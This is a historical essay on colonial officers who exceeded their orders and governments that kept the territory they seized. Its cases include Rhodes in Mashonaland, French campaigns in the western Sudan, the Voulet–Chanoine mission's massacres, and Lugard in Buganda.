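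A government could keep the land and punish the officer, which would take away his reward without requiring ministers to give up territory. But support at home often protected the officer, as it had Frere. A public quarrel would also embarrass ministers by showing that they had lost control of their agents, so they often preferred to accept the conquest quickly and cover up what had happened. After that, they could hardly punish the officer for disobedience.

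### Did ministers want the territory all along?

The model assumes that ministers did not want the conquest beforehand. If they secretly did, their acceptance needs no special explanation. Suppose they valued the territory at 16 instead of 10. Ordering the conquest would then bring a net gain of 1. But an open order might provoke protests from Parliament or a rival power that outweighed that gain, in which case ministers would prefer an officer to act unasked. In both cases, an outsider would see an officer conquer territory without orders and the government keep it.

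Anderson describes Rhodes's acquisition of Mashonaland as unauthorized, but Galbraith's account makes that hard to accept. Representatives of Rhodes's company left talks with Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, believing that he wanted them to back their claims to as much territory as possible, provided they did not antagonize Germany. The Colonial Secretary, Lord Knutsford, was more doubtful, and in February 1890 he asked when and how Lobengula had agreed to an occupation by armed police. The Foreign Office preferred to leave the decision to Sir Henry Loch, the High Commissioner in Cape Town, and the Colonial Office gave way. Loch, who wanted the region for Britain as much as Rhodes did, authorized the expedition. Lobengula had much better grounds than London for calling it unauthorized, since he insisted that he had given permission only for a few miners.

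Some ministers may not have decided whether they wanted a territory until somebody had taken it for them, so they neither really opposed the conquest nor secretly approved it. The government had powers to control Rhodes's company under its charter, but Galbraith thinks ministers left them unused because taking responsibility might mean spending money, and because Rhodes's aggressiveness made them increasingly timid.

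## French officers in the western Sudan, 1880 to 1894

Between 1880 and 1894, French commanders in the western Sudan, the savanna between Senegal and Lake Chad, repeatedly went beyond their orders, and France kept the land they conquered. The French government should have been able to stop them more easily than the British government could stop Rhodes, who had his own company's money behind him. The French officers drew state salaries, commanded state troops and depended on parliament for each year's budget.

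The standard history of these campaigns is Kanya-Forstner's *The Conquest of the Western Sudan* (1969), which began as a Cambridge thesis on the military's role in forming French policy. In *French Policy and the Origins of the Scramble for West Africa* (1969), Newbury and Kanya-Forstner date many of the orders and reports from the French archives. They also argue that ministers themselves began the push inland in 1879–80. If they are right, some of the later disobedience looks less serious.

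French policy changed abruptly. In July 1876 the navy ministry told the governor of Senegal that France was saving its strength to recover its position in Europe after a lost war, and could not take on costly commitments abroad. By 1880 ministers were planning a railway from the Senegal river to the Niger. That June, the deputy for Senegal told the budget commission that the trade of the western Sudan was worth about 300 million francs a year, a figure that nobody in Paris could check.

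### Borgnis-Desbordes from Kita to Bamako

In September 1880 the government gave Lieutenant-Colonel Gustave Borgnis-Desbordes command of the upper Senegal and made him responsible for exploration, defence and the railway. The governor of Senegal, Louis Brière de l'Isle, and the navy minister, Admiral Cloué, both sent him instructions that autumn. On 3 January 1881 an official named Michaux warned Cloué that the instructions contradicted the minister's solemn declarations of a peaceful policy and might seriously compromise him in parliament. Cloué wrote to the governor the next day.

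Borgnis-Desbordes had orders to stop at Kita, about halfway between the upper Senegal and the Niger. He reached it on 7 February. Within two weeks of receiving the order to halt, he destroyed Goubanko, a village fifteen kilometres further east. The minister had forbidden any move east because Captain Gallieni was then near Ségou negotiating with Ahmadu, the Tukulor ruler, who was holding him under something close to house arrest.

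Cloué ordered the troops back and removed the governor. Borgnis-Desbordes complained but withdrew, and went home to Paris that summer, where the ministry began to treat him as its expert on the region. His report of July 1881 told the ministry that "the peaceful conquest of the Niger is an illusion."

| Season | Orders from Paris | What he did | What Paris did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–81 | Stop at Kita | Occupied Kita and destroyed Goubanko | Ordered him back, removed the governor, and approved another fort beyond Kita |
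| 1881–82 | Build the new fort, but none at Bamako | Crossed the Niger and attacked Samori's army at Kiniéran | Reprimanded him, left him in command, and ordered the occupation of Bamako |
| 1882–83 | Occupy Bamako | Attacked the Tukulor fortress at Murgula, captured Daba and built a fort at Bamako | Kept Bamako, made him a colonel, and put him in charge of the region's affairs at the ministry |

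The French attack at Kiniéran had the most serious consequences. Samori Touré was building an empire south of the upper Niger, and his troops were besieging the town when the column arrived. Borgnis-Desbordes described the attack as a reprisal. The attack began a war that lasted, with truces, until the French captured Samori in 1898.

Bamako, the conquest for which Borgnis-Desbordes became famous, was authorized, though he had done much to shape the order himself. By 1882 Admiral Jauréguiberry, who favoured expansion, was navy minister, and parliament had approved 7.5 million francs for the railway, twice the sum requested earlier. Borgnis-Desbordes spent July and August in Paris arguing that the line could not be finished in reasonable time unless the army kept advancing. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner date the ministerial decision to 21 August.

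Jauréguiberry gave the order without consulting the new governor of Senegal, Captain Vallon, who then had to hand over his garrison for the campaign. Vallon resigned in the autumn, the fourth governor to go in two years. Cloué had removed Brière de l'Isle, an epidemic had killed Brière's successor, and Jauréguiberry had replaced the next governor, Colonel Canard, after Canard had spent the early months of 1882 in correspondence with Borgnis-Desbordes. The governor was supposed to be Borgnis-Desbordes's superior, but Borgnis-Desbordes outlasted all four. He could also appeal directly to the ministry, because he knew it well and the governors were unfamiliar with the Niger.

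### One decision a year

The main advances all came in the dry season. Borgnis-Desbordes occupied Kita and Bamako in February. His successors took Ségou in April 1890, Nioro on 1 January 1891 and Timbuktu in January 1894. Large columns could hardly move during the summer rains, when a commander could sail home to argue for his next campaign.

Ministers set policy about once a year, in late summer or autumn. Borgnis-Desbordes received his instructions from the minister on 4 October 1880 and 3 September 1881, and the decision on Bamako came in August 1882. By 1881 ministers were taking his advice before they instructed him. If he exceeded his orders in February, they could reprimand him in the spring, but by the time they wrote the next set, he had a new fort or a new enemy, and they had to start their discussion from that situation.

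Control was still possible despite this rhythm. Cloué got the troops back to Kita in 1881. He had heard about Goubanko well before he received the commander's full report on the campaign, dated 6 July, some five months after the attack. The officers were not cut off for long either, because the telegraph line advanced with the army. It reached Bamako on 19 April 1883, less than three months after work on the fort began. Faster communication should have strengthened the ministry, but soldiers guarded the line and decided much of what was sent along it.

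Officers also gave the ministry reasons to expand further. In 1878, before Borgnis-Desbordes took command, the ministry refused to let Brière de l'Isle attack the Tukulor in the province of Kaarta. He answered that they threatened a new French protectorate and that British agents were at work there. The ministry gave way, and French troops destroyed the fort at Sabouciré. Ministers also had their own fears about the British. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner note that they decided to put gunboats on the Niger partly because of rumours that the British were moving upriver towards Timbuktu.

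Some of the dangers were real, but the officers had helped to create them. Samori's forces attacked the new fort at Bamako in April 1883. The attack was a good reason to strengthen the garrison, but the officers had helped to cause the war with Samori.

Forts needed funding after they were built. Roberts (2022) writes in the introduction to *Conflicts of Colonialism* that members of parliament came to resent the "constant budget overruns" as well as the officers' independence and disregard for ministers' orders. Parliament voted money for a season, the commander spent more, and the government then had to either pay the difference or leave a garrison without supplies.

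Part of the cost of these campaigns never appeared in the budget. France had abolished slavery in its colonies in 1848, but its African soldiers in the Sudan expected captives as their share of the plunder, and officers handed them out to keep the men loyal. Captives were easy to sell, and Klein (2010), in *Conquest of the Sudan*, quotes Gallieni's remark of 1885 that the slave trade made up most of the region's transactions. Because captives were part of the soldiers' pay, limits on spending restrained war less than they appeared to from Paris.

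### Gallieni's interval and Ahmadu's bargain

Gallieni, who commanded from 1886 to 1888, preferred to extend French influence by treaty rather than conquest, though he did not mean the treaties to last. In October 1881 he had told the ministry that his unratified treaty with Sultan Ahmadu would disappear naturally once France controlled the Niger. Until then, he said, it would keep the British out and lull Ahmadu's suspicions. In November 1886 he instructed an expedition that the states of the upper Niger had to come under French protection.

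He also needed peace for the moment. From 1885 the French were fighting Mamadou Lamine, a Soninke leader whose rising threatened their posts on the Senegal, and they wanted to keep him from joining forces with Ahmadu. They made treaties with Samori in 1886 and 1887, and with Ahmadu in May 1887.

Gueye and Boahen set out Ahmadu's own reasons for signing. His father had created the Tukulor empire by conquest, and many of its people, above all the Bambara, wanted their independence back. His brothers disputed his right to rule. In 1866 his army was smaller than the one his father had used to build the empire, with about 4,000 religious students at its core and 11,000 foot soldiers. Most of the students came from Futa Toro, which the French controlled. He needed trade to pay for weapons, and the French could cut off both the trade and the recruits.

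When the French occupied Bamako in 1883, Ahmadu responded only by forbidding trade with them. In 1884 he led a large army up the Niger towards Bamako, and the French supply line was then long and weakly held. Instead of attacking it, he turned away to besiege Nioro, where his brother ruled too independently for his liking. He won, but the siege weakened his army and left him needing French goodwill even more.

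Ahmadu was probably right that he could not fight the French and his own subjects together. His mistake, easier to see in hindsight, was to rely on an ally that needed him only temporarily. In 1888 the French finished their campaign against Mamadou Lamine. By then they also had a treaty with Samori, and they no longer needed one with Ahmadu.

### Archinard against the Tukulor empire

Louis Archinard, another artillery officer, took over the command in 1888. In February 1889 he attacked the Tukulor fortress at Kundian, which stood on the French route south. It had double masonry walls, and its garrison had stripped the thatch from the roofs to keep fire from spreading. Archinard shelled it with mountain guns for eight hours before he opened a breach, and the defenders then fought from house to house.

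For the next campaign, Archinard brought heavier guns and a hundred shells filled with melinite, a new high explosive. He captured Ségou, the Tukulor capital, in April 1890. From there he took the fortress at Wesebugu, where the Bambara defenders, loyal to Ahmadu, fought until all were dead. After capturing Koniakary as well, he told Ahmadu to surrender and retire to a village as a private person.

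Until then Ahmadu had met each French advance mostly with protests, letters and trade bans, but now he fought. In June his soldiers attacked the railway, and in one skirmish that followed, a French force of 125 had 43 men killed or wounded. In September, when floods had cut off Koniakary, the Tukulor tried to retake it and failed. Their best chance came during the rains, when the French could not campaign.

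These attacks came after the fall of Ségou, but they gave Archinard a real threat to answer in the next dry season. He marched on Nioro, scattered the Tukulor army on 23 December and entered the town on 1 January 1891. The Tukulor counter-attacked two days later and were routed. By Gueye and Boahen's figures, Ahmadu lost more than 3,000 men killed or captured. He withdrew east to Macina, on the middle Niger, and later went into exile in Hausa country.

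Archinard presented the conquest of Ségou as a restoration of the Bambara rulers whom the Tukulor had overthrown. *Conquest and Construction of Indirect Rule in the French Soudan, 1886–1891* (Roberts 2022) describes how Archinard made Mari Jara king there under a French protectorate. This argument was useful in Paris because a protectorate sounded cheaper than a colony and left the army free to move on. In 1891 Archinard gave Sinsani, a town further down the Niger, to Mademba Sèye, a Senegalese telegraph official who had led African auxiliaries for him. That region had never had a king, so there was no dynasty to restore.

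Roberts judges the arrangement at Ségou a failure. Revolts spread through the region between 1890 and 1893, and rebels besieged Mademba in Sinsani until French troops rescued him. Archinard eventually abolished the kingdom at Ségou. The method was meant to save troops and money, but it required more of both and gave the army new reasons to campaign in territory it had already conquered.

In 1893, while destroying the Tukulor empire, Archinard moved into Macina. He occupied Jenne, a trading town on a tributary of the Niger, and installed Aguibu as ruler at Bandiagara. Aguibu was a Tukulor prince, a brother of Ahmadu, and had sided with the French. *The Bandiagara Emirate*, a dissertation on the region, describes how the French at first ruled through men like Aguibu but soon came to prefer local chiefs, and placed newly conquered people directly under nearby French posts.

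### The second war with Samori

Samori was a harder opponent than Ahmadu, who had inherited a divided empire. Samori was still expanding his own when the French met him. He too signed treaties, but he relied mainly on his army, which in 1887 had 30,000 to 35,000 infantry and about 3,000 cavalry. The army was organized in permanent units and partly equipped with European-style weapons.

War broke out again in 1891. According to Crowder, each side accused the other of breaking the treaty of 1887. Archinard and then two other colonels, Humbert and Combes, fought a series of campaigns that *Europe and Africa*, an older general history, calls "brilliant". The colonels did Samori great damage, but they did not capture him or destroy his army. As long as he remained in the field, a commander could say with some truth that peace depended on another campaign, which parliament then had to pay for.

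It is harder to say which of Archinard's conquests broke a specific order. Roberts describes the disregard for ministers in general terms and does not list the instructions for Ségou, Nioro and Macina. The evidence supports little more than Crowder's statement that the army on the upper Niger had "virtual autonomy of action". A commander with that much freedom may not have needed to disobey very often. Some officers even accused ministers of taking fright at advances that those ministers had advised or ordered.

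By 1893 the government had lost patience, and it recalled Archinard and stopped operations in the Sudan, which gave Samori several years to recover. Théophile Delcassé, the under-secretary for the colonies, chose a civilian, Albert Grodet, to govern the territory. Grodet was a lawyer who had governed Martinique and French Guiana, where he was known for controlling subordinates tightly and for poor judgement. Delcassé told him that the period of conquest "must be considered definitely at an end".

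### Timbuktu

Grodet took up the appointment too late, in November. Lieutenant-Colonel Eugène Bonnier had left Bordeaux on 5 August to act as military commander until a governor arrived. He had been Borgnis-Desbordes's orderly officer for seven years, and Archinard had advised him to carry out an existing plan to take Timbuktu. Accounts differ on what the government had told him. In one, he sailed without any instructions. In another, he set out for Timbuktu despite strict orders not to. Both could be true if the government sent the ban after he sailed, but whether he was disobeying it when the expedition began depends on when he received it.

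Grodet reached Kayes, the capital of the colony, on 26 December 1893. The same day, Bonnier left Ségou, about 560 kilometres to the east, with some 200 African riflemen in canoes. Major Joseph Joffre, an engineer who had come out to build the railway, followed overland with a larger column.

Grodet at once sent word that he had taken charge. Bonnier answered on 27 December that he was making a tour of inspection of the northern frontier. An exchange that fast over such a distance must have gone mostly by telegraph, so neither man could blame slow mail. McGregor writes in *Marching to Timbuktu* that Bonnier had prepared for the governor's arrival by telling his subordinates to obey Grodet in everything except military matters. Officers had also removed the code books from Kayes, so Grodet could not read the army's messages, and he complained of "a wall of silence".

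Two gunboats went ahead of Bonnier under a naval lieutenant, Boiteux, who had orders to wait at Mopti. He went on without permission to Kabara, the river port for Timbuktu, and walked into Timbuktu unopposed with a handful of Europeans and African sailors. On 28 December, Tuareg nomads, who dominated the country around the city, attacked the men he had left with the boats and killed his second-in-command and 16 to 19 others.

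Bonnier discovered at Mopti that the gunboats had gone, and on 1 January 1894 he followed them through the marshes of the Niger's inland delta. Several canoes sank, including one carrying his artillery. When Grodet's order to return to Ségou reached him, he replied that he had to rescue Boiteux, who was in trouble. Whatever the government had said in August, Grodet's order was clear, and Bonnier refused it. The emergency was real, but Bonnier had been heading for Timbuktu before it happened. According to McGregor, he also assured Grodet that taking the city would require no new spending.

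On 5 January Grodet dismissed Bonnier and Joffre from their commands. Bonnier still reached Timbuktu on the 10th. He accused Boiteux of leaving the main force and abandoning his boats to be first into the city, and confined him to quarters for thirty days. Grodet's charge against Bonnier was much the same. The army rewarded officers for getting ahead of their orders, which gave lieutenants little reason to wait for their superiors.

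Two days later, west of the city, Bonnier seized more than 500 cattle, sheep and camels from a Tuareg camp. Before dawn on 15 January the Tuareg attacked Bonnier's camp, stampeding the captured animals through it. They killed Bonnier, eleven other officers and about seventy of his men. By all accounts he had posted too few guards, though they differ on whether he had put up a thorn fence.

McGregor's popular account dates Bonnier's entry into Timbuktu to December 1894, which cannot be right because Bonnier died on 15 January 1894. Joffre's report in *A Tombouctou* covers operations from 25 December 1893 to 10 July 1894. Joffre was still fighting his way north at Niafounké on 20 January and reached Timbuktu in February.

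Joffre had also officially lost his command, but he was now the senior officer within reach of Timbuktu, and he stayed. Bonnier's promise about money was soon broken. *My March to Timbuctoo* (Joffre, 1915), the English edition of the report, has a chapter on the new Fort Bonnier, a blockhouse at Kabara, and posts at Korioumé and Goundam, all of which needed garrisons. McGregor writes that for about six months Joffre ignored explicit orders to show restraint and took revenge on Tuareg groups, including some that had played no part in the attack.

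Paris kept Timbuktu and promoted Joffre. The disaster probably made withdrawal harder, since leaving the city after losing a dozen officers would have looked like a Tuareg victory. Critics in France blamed Bonnier for carelessness rather than asking why he had been there. The army disciplined Boiteux, the most junior of the three, and he killed himself in 1897.

Grodet spent another year and a half trying to govern. In 1894 he banned the distribution of captives, but his commanders tried to keep the ban from their soldiers, fearing they would desert. Appointing civilians to the main administrative posts might have given him some control, but the country was too unsettled, largely because of the wars he had come to stop. Officers blamed him for military failures elsewhere in the region. In 1895 the government recalled him before the end of his term and replaced him with Colonel Edgard de Trentinian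 of the marine infantry.

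## The Voulet–Chanoine mission, 1898 to 1899

*The Killer Trail* (2009), by the historian Bertrand Taithe, describes how in April 1899 Paris ordered Colonel de Trentinian, who was still governing French Sudan, to send an officer after two captains, Paul Voulet and Julien Chanoine. They were leading a large column east towards Lake Chad, and a Paris newspaper had published accusations that they were massacring villagers and beheading porters. Trentinian sent Lieutenant-Colonel Arsène Klobb, who reached them in July with an order removing Voulet from command. Voulet ordered his men to shoot Klobb, and they did. Bonnier and Joffre had also kept their commands after a governor dismissed them in 1894, but without firing on a French officer.

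### A large column on a small budget

The mission was Voulet's own idea, and he promoted it to further his career. In 1896 he and Chanoine had conquered the Mossi kingdoms, in today's Burkina Faso, and taken their capital, Ouagadougou. The journalist Rémi Carayol (2025), in *Colonne Voulet-Chanoine*, quotes Chanoine describing the people there as "barbarians who understand only force". By Taithe's account, Paris welcomed both men home as heroes. President Félix Faure received Voulet, who proposed a new expedition to the minister of colonies in January 1898. Chanoine's father, a general, was close to the minister of war and soon held that office himself.

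Voulet's instructions were to explore the country between the Niger and Lake Chad and put it under French protection. The minister added that he did not claim to be able to tell Voulet which route to take or how to behave towards African rulers. Ministers probably knew little of the country, which partly excuses their leaving the route open but not their leaving his conduct open. Voulet had already told the governor of French Sudan that he meant to burn villages to crush resistance. It is therefore hard to say that he exceeded his orders during the first months of the march. He had permission to conquer, and the first explicit order that he clearly refused was the one Klobb brought.

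Voulet had asked for Maxim guns (early machine guns), a mountain gun and 270 regular soldiers. The government gave him very little money, and he set out with about 70 regulars and some 400 irregulars, whom he had to train on the march. *The Killer Trail*, a review of Taithe's book in the London Review of Books, puts the column in early 1899 at 600 soldiers, 600 to 800 porters, 200 women and 100 slaves, with 150 horses and 500 cattle. It had 30 tons of baggage, including an ice-making machine and a twenty-volume encyclopedia, and needed 40 tons of water a day. Klobb, who commanded at Timbuktu, met Voulet there in November 1898 and urged him to travel lighter. Voulet ignored the advice but accepted 90 more soldiers from him.

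Like earlier commanders in the Sudan, Voulet rewarded his soldiers with captives. He had to attack villages to get them, and each new group of captives gave the column more people to feed. The column eventually numbered about 2,000. Koran-Kalgo, one of the villages it destroyed, had 600 inhabitants according to the officers' own dispatch, less than a third of that number. Villagers who handed over everything faced starvation, and Voulet treated those who hesitated as enemies.

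Before the column left, Jean-Baptiste Chaudié, the governor of French West Africa, sent the minister an accurate warning. He wrote that Voulet would be at war as soon as he left French territory, that the men would be "driven by hunger to steal what they cannot get", that porters would run away, and that Voulet would use violence to keep them. The mission went ahead anyway, so the ministry could not plead, as ministers elsewhere could, that its agents had failed to inform it.

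### How Paris found out

The killing began on land France already controlled. On 8 January 1899 the column sacked Sansané Haoussa, on the Niger, because villagers had wounded a couple of soldiers. It killed 101 people, thirty of them women and children. Later that month Lieutenant Louis Peteau told Voulet he had had enough and was leaving. Voulet dismissed him on 29 January for lack of discipline and enthusiasm.

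When Voulet got rid of Peteau, a critic, he sent him back within reach of the post. Peteau described what he had seen in a letter to his fiancée on 15 February. She contacted her deputy in parliament, who forwarded the letter to the minister of colonies, Antoine Guillain. Details from Peteau's letters also reached the daily paper *Le Matin*.

| Date in 1899 | Event | Days after Peteau's letter |
|---|---|---|
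| 15 February | Peteau writes to his fiancée | 0 |
| 20 April | The cabinet decides to remove the captains | 64 |
| 25 April | Klobb receives orders to pursue them | 69 |
| 8 May | The column massacres the people of Birni-N'Konni | 82 |
| 10 July | Klobb makes contact near Zinder | 145 |
| 14 July | Voulet's men kill Klobb | 149 |

The telegraph sped up only one step, sending the order from Paris to the Sudan, which took about five days. It had already taken 64 days for the news from the Niger to reach Paris and the cabinet to make a decision. Klobb and about fifty riflemen then followed the column for 76 days, covering more than 2,000 kilometres at roughly 26 kilometres a day. The massacre at Birni-N'Konni came 18 days after the cabinet's decision, too soon for any messenger to have caught the column.

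An order sent in February might have stopped the column before it reached Birni-N'Konni. Chams (2017), drawing on French newspapers of the time, writes in *Voulet-Chanoine* that Peteau also reported the captains to Trentinian, the governor, who ignored him. Chams is careless with dates, so the claim needs better support. If it is true, distance was a poor excuse. A party that left in mid-February and travelled at Klobb's pace would have had until early May to catch the column before Birni-N'Konni, with less ground to cover than he had.

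Guillain sent a telegram ordering an inquiry into the newspaper's story. Three days later he sent a second, listing the allegations, among them that riflemen had to bring severed hands to their captains as proof that they had carried out orders. Taithe describes the second telegram as an order to arrest the two men, and The Spectator reported in August that Klobb was to bring them before a court. Guillain was more hesitant in the text that Taithe prints. He hoped that the allegations were unfounded, and wrote that if they proved true the captains could not go on leading the mission "without a great shame for France". He wanted new leaders for the expedition but did not cancel it.

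Ministers may also have worried about Britain. An agreement of June 1898 had assigned the Sokoto region to the British, and Voulet's route ran into it, which was a geopolitical risk in Anderson's terms. Peteau's reports can hardly have prompted this worry, because he left the column at about the time it turned east from the Niger, and the telegram that Taithe prints mentions only the atrocities.

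### The killing of Klobb

The column fought its way east while Paris deliberated. At Lougou on 16 April, the Azna, who had no firearms, resisted under their queen, Sarraounia. They held out in thick bush until early afternoon, killing four of Voulet's soldiers and wounding six. The French fired 7,000 cartridges before the Azna withdrew. At Birni-N'Konni three weeks later, the column killed at least a thousand people, according to Carayol, and carried off hundreds of women and girls.

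Klobb had found the accusations hard to believe. According to his second-in-command, Lieutenant Octave Meynier, the bodies at Birni-N'Konni convinced him. Even then, Klobb wrote that he would send Voulet and Chanoine back but do what he could to prevent a scandal. On 5 July he noted in his diary that villagers ran away when they saw him coming and dropped their bows and arrows at the sight of his riflemen.

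On 10 July villagers near Zinder told Klobb that Voulet was a few hours ahead. Klobb sent a sergeant and two soldiers with a letter removing Voulet from command and ordering him home. Voulet replied that he had 600 guns against Klobb's 50 and would use them if Klobb came closer. He and Chanoine kept the letter from the other officers and sent them out on raids for the next few days.

On the morning of 14 July, near the village of Dankori, Klobb told his men not to fire under any circumstances and walked forward alone, wearing full dress uniform and his medal. He was relying on his rank, as he did not believe that French officers or their riflemen would kill a superior or let anyone else do so. He did not know that Voulet had hidden the order, or that no officer except Chanoine would be there to object. Voulet had two volleys fired into the air. When Klobb spoke to the soldiers about their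 duty, Voulet threatened them with a pistol and ordered them to shoot. They killed Klobb and wounded Meynier.

Voulet then told his officers what he had done. He declared that he was no longer French but a black chief, and that he would found an empire with the 600 men devoted to him. Chanoine was the only officer who joined him.

The soldiers' devotion lasted two days. On 16 July an informer warned Voulet that they were about to mutiny. Voulet shot the man for warning him too late, then lectured the troops on obedience while firing at them. They fired back and killed Chanoine. Voulet escaped into the dark, and a sentry killed him the next morning when he tried to re-enter the camp. *Heart of Darkness*, another review of Taithe's book, published in the New Republic, gives a different account, in which soldiers shot Voulet in his tent and Chanoine charged them on horseback shouting "France!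 France!"

Voulet had treated the 600 guns as his own, though he commanded the men in the name of France. According to the London Review of Books, the soldiers had put up with floggings and executions because French service gave them status and the promise of a reward. Once he renounced France he could offer them neither, and following him would have meant never going home. He also needed his officers, and hiding Klobb's letter had kept them out of the way for only four days. When they learned the truth, they had to choose between France and a man who had murdered their superior. A sergeant soon offered the soldiers' loyalty to one of these officers, Lieutenant Pallier.

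News of the captains' deaths took about three months to reach the newspapers. The New Zealand Herald's *The French Soudan Tragedy*, a cable from Paris dated 19 October 1899, attributed the killings to the soldiers' loyalty to France. Loyalty is doubtful as a full explanation, because within weeks of pledging themselves to Pallier, the soldiers threatened to kill him too unless he promised to send them back to the Sudan. Fear of Voulet and the wish to go home probably mattered at least as much.

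### France completes the mission

Pallier captured Zinder on 30 July, sixteen days after Klobb's death. After threats from the soldiers, he led 300 of them back to the Sudan. Another 270 agreed to serve for one more year under Lieutenant Paul Joalland, with Meynier as his second. They killed the sultan of Zinder in a skirmish in September and went on to Lake Chad, where they met two more French expeditions, one from Algeria and one from the Congo. On 22 April 1900 the combined force defeated and killed Rabih az-Zubayr, the ruler the original mission had set out to fight. That September the French government created the military territory of Chad.

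The film-maker Rob Lemkin writes in *What France owes to Niger* that the column committed its worst atrocities in the British zone, south of the line Britain and France had drawn in 1890. In an exchange he dates to 1906, Britain gave France fertile land along the border, including Birni-N'Konni, in return for French fishing rights off Newfoundland. Lemkin argues that the colony of Niger could not have survived without the territory the mission had won.

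By keeping these lands, Paris accepted what the captains' methods had gained, though this was not ratification in the usual sense, since it had ordered the expedition. The mission's success also protected the surviving officers from court martial, and Joalland and Meynier both became generals.

### Two madmen

The scandal became public in August 1899, during the Dreyfus affair, the dispute over a Jewish officer whom the army had wrongly convicted of treason. The press was split between papers that would print almost any accusation against the army and papers that would defend it against any charge. General Chanoine accused Dreyfus's supporters of plotting against his son. Chams describes how *Le Petit Journal* excused the mission, arguing that it had to force its way through or be destroyed.

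The mission's main critic in parliament was Paul Vigné d'Octon, a doctor and novelist who had become a deputy. On 7 December 1900 he proposed a commission of inquiry, but the government refused, calling the idea "dangerous and purposeless". He also published a pamphlet against the colonial army, *La Gloire du Sabre* (1900). He argued that sexual relations with enslaved African women had corrupted the captains, and so put much of the blame for their behaviour on Africa.

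The ministry of colonies closed its own inquiry on 1 December 1902. It found that the heat had driven Voulet and Chanoine mad with "soudanite", a supposed illness of Europeans in the Sudan that people linked to boredom, isolation and drink. The finding was convenient because both men were dead, and if they had been insane there was less reason to ask who had approved an expedition that could not feed itself.

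Taithe does not think madness is needed to explain what the captains did. Forced porterage, payment in captives and killing to set an example were already part of French conquest. The historian Camille Lefebvre agrees, and Carayol quotes her description of the column's violence as an amplified version of ordinary practice. According to Times Higher Education's summary, Taithe argues that governments' condemnation of an "excess" hides how common the practice is. The captains' earlier careers support his argument, since they had used much the same methods against the Mossi and a president had welcomed them on their return.

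If the violence was ordinary, the reaction to it still needs explaining. The London Review of Books attributes it to reports in the Paris press, and suggests that the captains might have got away with the violence if the scandal had stayed within colonial circles. Peteau's letter reached the minister through a deputy, but the first telegram was a request to investigate what *Le Matin* had printed. Publicity at least made it harder for the minister to do nothing.

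### Whose account survives

Much of the story of the mutiny comes from officers who had reason to slant it, and Taithe warns that they may have shaped it to put all the blame on the two dead captains. By the time French authorities reached the scene, someone had destroyed Voulet's and Chanoine's notes and photographs, along with Klobb's papers. The claim that Voulet hid Klobb's letter calls for particular caution, because it cleared the other officers of knowing about the order and doing nothing.

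Klobb's widow published his last diary as *Dernier carnet de route* (1905), together with an official report on his death. The diary is the best French source for the destruction along the route, because Klobb wrote as he travelled and had at first doubted the charges, but it does not cover the mutiny. Joalland's memoir, *Le Drame de Dankori* (1930), appeared three decades after the events, when he was a general with a reputation to protect. Klobb and Meynier's *A la recherche de Voulet* (2001) reissues a book that Klobb's widow published in 1931. Meynier was with Klobb at Dankori and had no part in Voulet's earlier crimes, which makes him a better witness to the shooting than Joalland. He then served as Joalland's deputy, so their accounts may not be fully independent.

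Nigerien testimony includes details that the officers had little reason to write down. Tsalhatu was thirteen when the column attacked Birni-N'Konni, and he climbed the town wall with a friend to watch. In 1979, aged 93, he told the historian Djibo Hamani that the French killed everyone who tried to flee and picked out anyone well dressed, assuming they worked for the sultan leading the defence. He remembered the French staying for thirteen days. He was speaking eighty years after the attack, but burying the dead took five days according to an account by one of the attackers, cited by Lemkin, which supports his description of the scale of the killing.

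The death tolls are less certain. Hosseini Tahirou Amadou, a history teacher who worked in Dioundiou, counts 373 dead there on 24 February 1899, while Carayol gives 300 in mid-February. Estimates for the whole march range from thousands to tens of thousands. The Nigerien writer Abdoulaye Mamani made the queen who fought at Lougou the heroine of his novel *Sarraounia* (1980). He called it a politically committed work, and it is better evidence of how Nigeriens remember the conquest than of what happened in the battle.

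### The claim against France

In 2021 Amadou, Lemkin and people from the affected communities began preparing a claim for reparations. After more than two years' work, they submitted a fifty-page dossier to the United Nations special rapporteur on truth and justice. It asks mainly for acknowledgement, an apology and access to the colonial archives. These are in Aix-en-Provence, and most Nigeriens cannot afford the trip or cannot get a visa. Amadou also wants France to return looted objects and pay financial compensation.

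The rapporteur, Bernard Duhaime, and eight colleagues raised the claim with France in April 2025. France replied on 19 June, calling the accusations "allegations" and arguing that the conventions the claimants cited did not exist in 1899. It also said it was open to dialogue with the Nigerien authorities and to research into where objects had come from. Lemkin, who has a stake in the claim, was surprised that France replied at all, and saw a small opening in the response. Carayol reads it as a refusal, and a French diplomatic source told him that there would be no follow-up because France was not obliged to provide one.

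Calling the central facts "allegations" is hard to defend. Lefebvre says the file on the affair in France's national archives runs to more than a thousand pages, and the minister's own 1899 telegram lists many of the crimes. France could admit the massacres without conceding the separate legal argument.

Diplomacy is the more immediate obstacle. France insists on dealing with a Nigerien government, but it has had no relations with the one in Niamey since the coup of July 2023. The French foreign ministry made talks conditional on the release of the deposed president, Mohamed Bazoum. In September 2025 the military government's prime minister, Ali Lamine Zeine, demanded at the UN General Assembly that France recognize its crimes.

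## Lugard, Goldie and Phillips in Uganda and Nigeria

The country around Sokoto, whose northern edge Voulet's column crossed in 1899, was British only because France had agreed to stay out of it. In 1903 Sir Frederick Lugard, the High Commissioner for Northern Nigeria, conquered Sokoto and the neighbouring emirate of Kano. He prepared the campaign for months without telling London, but ministers approved it before his troops marched. By then he had spent more than ten years dealing with governments reluctant to pay for territory he wanted them to hold.

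### Lugard in Buganda

Lugard was an army officer on leave, working for the Imperial British East Africa Company, when he marched into Buganda in December 1890 to get a treaty for the company. Buganda was a kingdom on the northern shore of Lake Victoria, and an agreement with Germany that July had placed it in the British sphere. Within about a week, the king, Mwanga, signed a treaty accepting the company's protection. Mwanga's power was limited because most of the chiefs belonged to rival Protestant and Catholic parties, which had ties to British and French missionaries.

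The company could not afford to stay in Buganda, and in 1891 its directors ordered Lugard to withdraw. The order reached him around the end of the year, but he hardly had time to decide whether to obey it. British supporters of the Protestant missions had raised enough money for another year, and the news reached him in early January 1892. On 24 January fighting broke out at Mengo, the capital. Lugard had given guns to the Protestants, and he turned his Maxim gun on the Catholics, who fled.

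Lugard went home later that year and spent the autumn speaking at public meetings and writing to newspapers in favour of keeping Buganda. The Liberal cabinet was split. The prime minister, William Gladstone, wanted to leave, and the foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, wanted to stay. The cabinet sent Sir Gerald Portal, the consul-general at Zanzibar, to report on what to do. Portal raised the British flag on 1 April 1893, months before he finished his report, and the government declared a protectorate in 1894.

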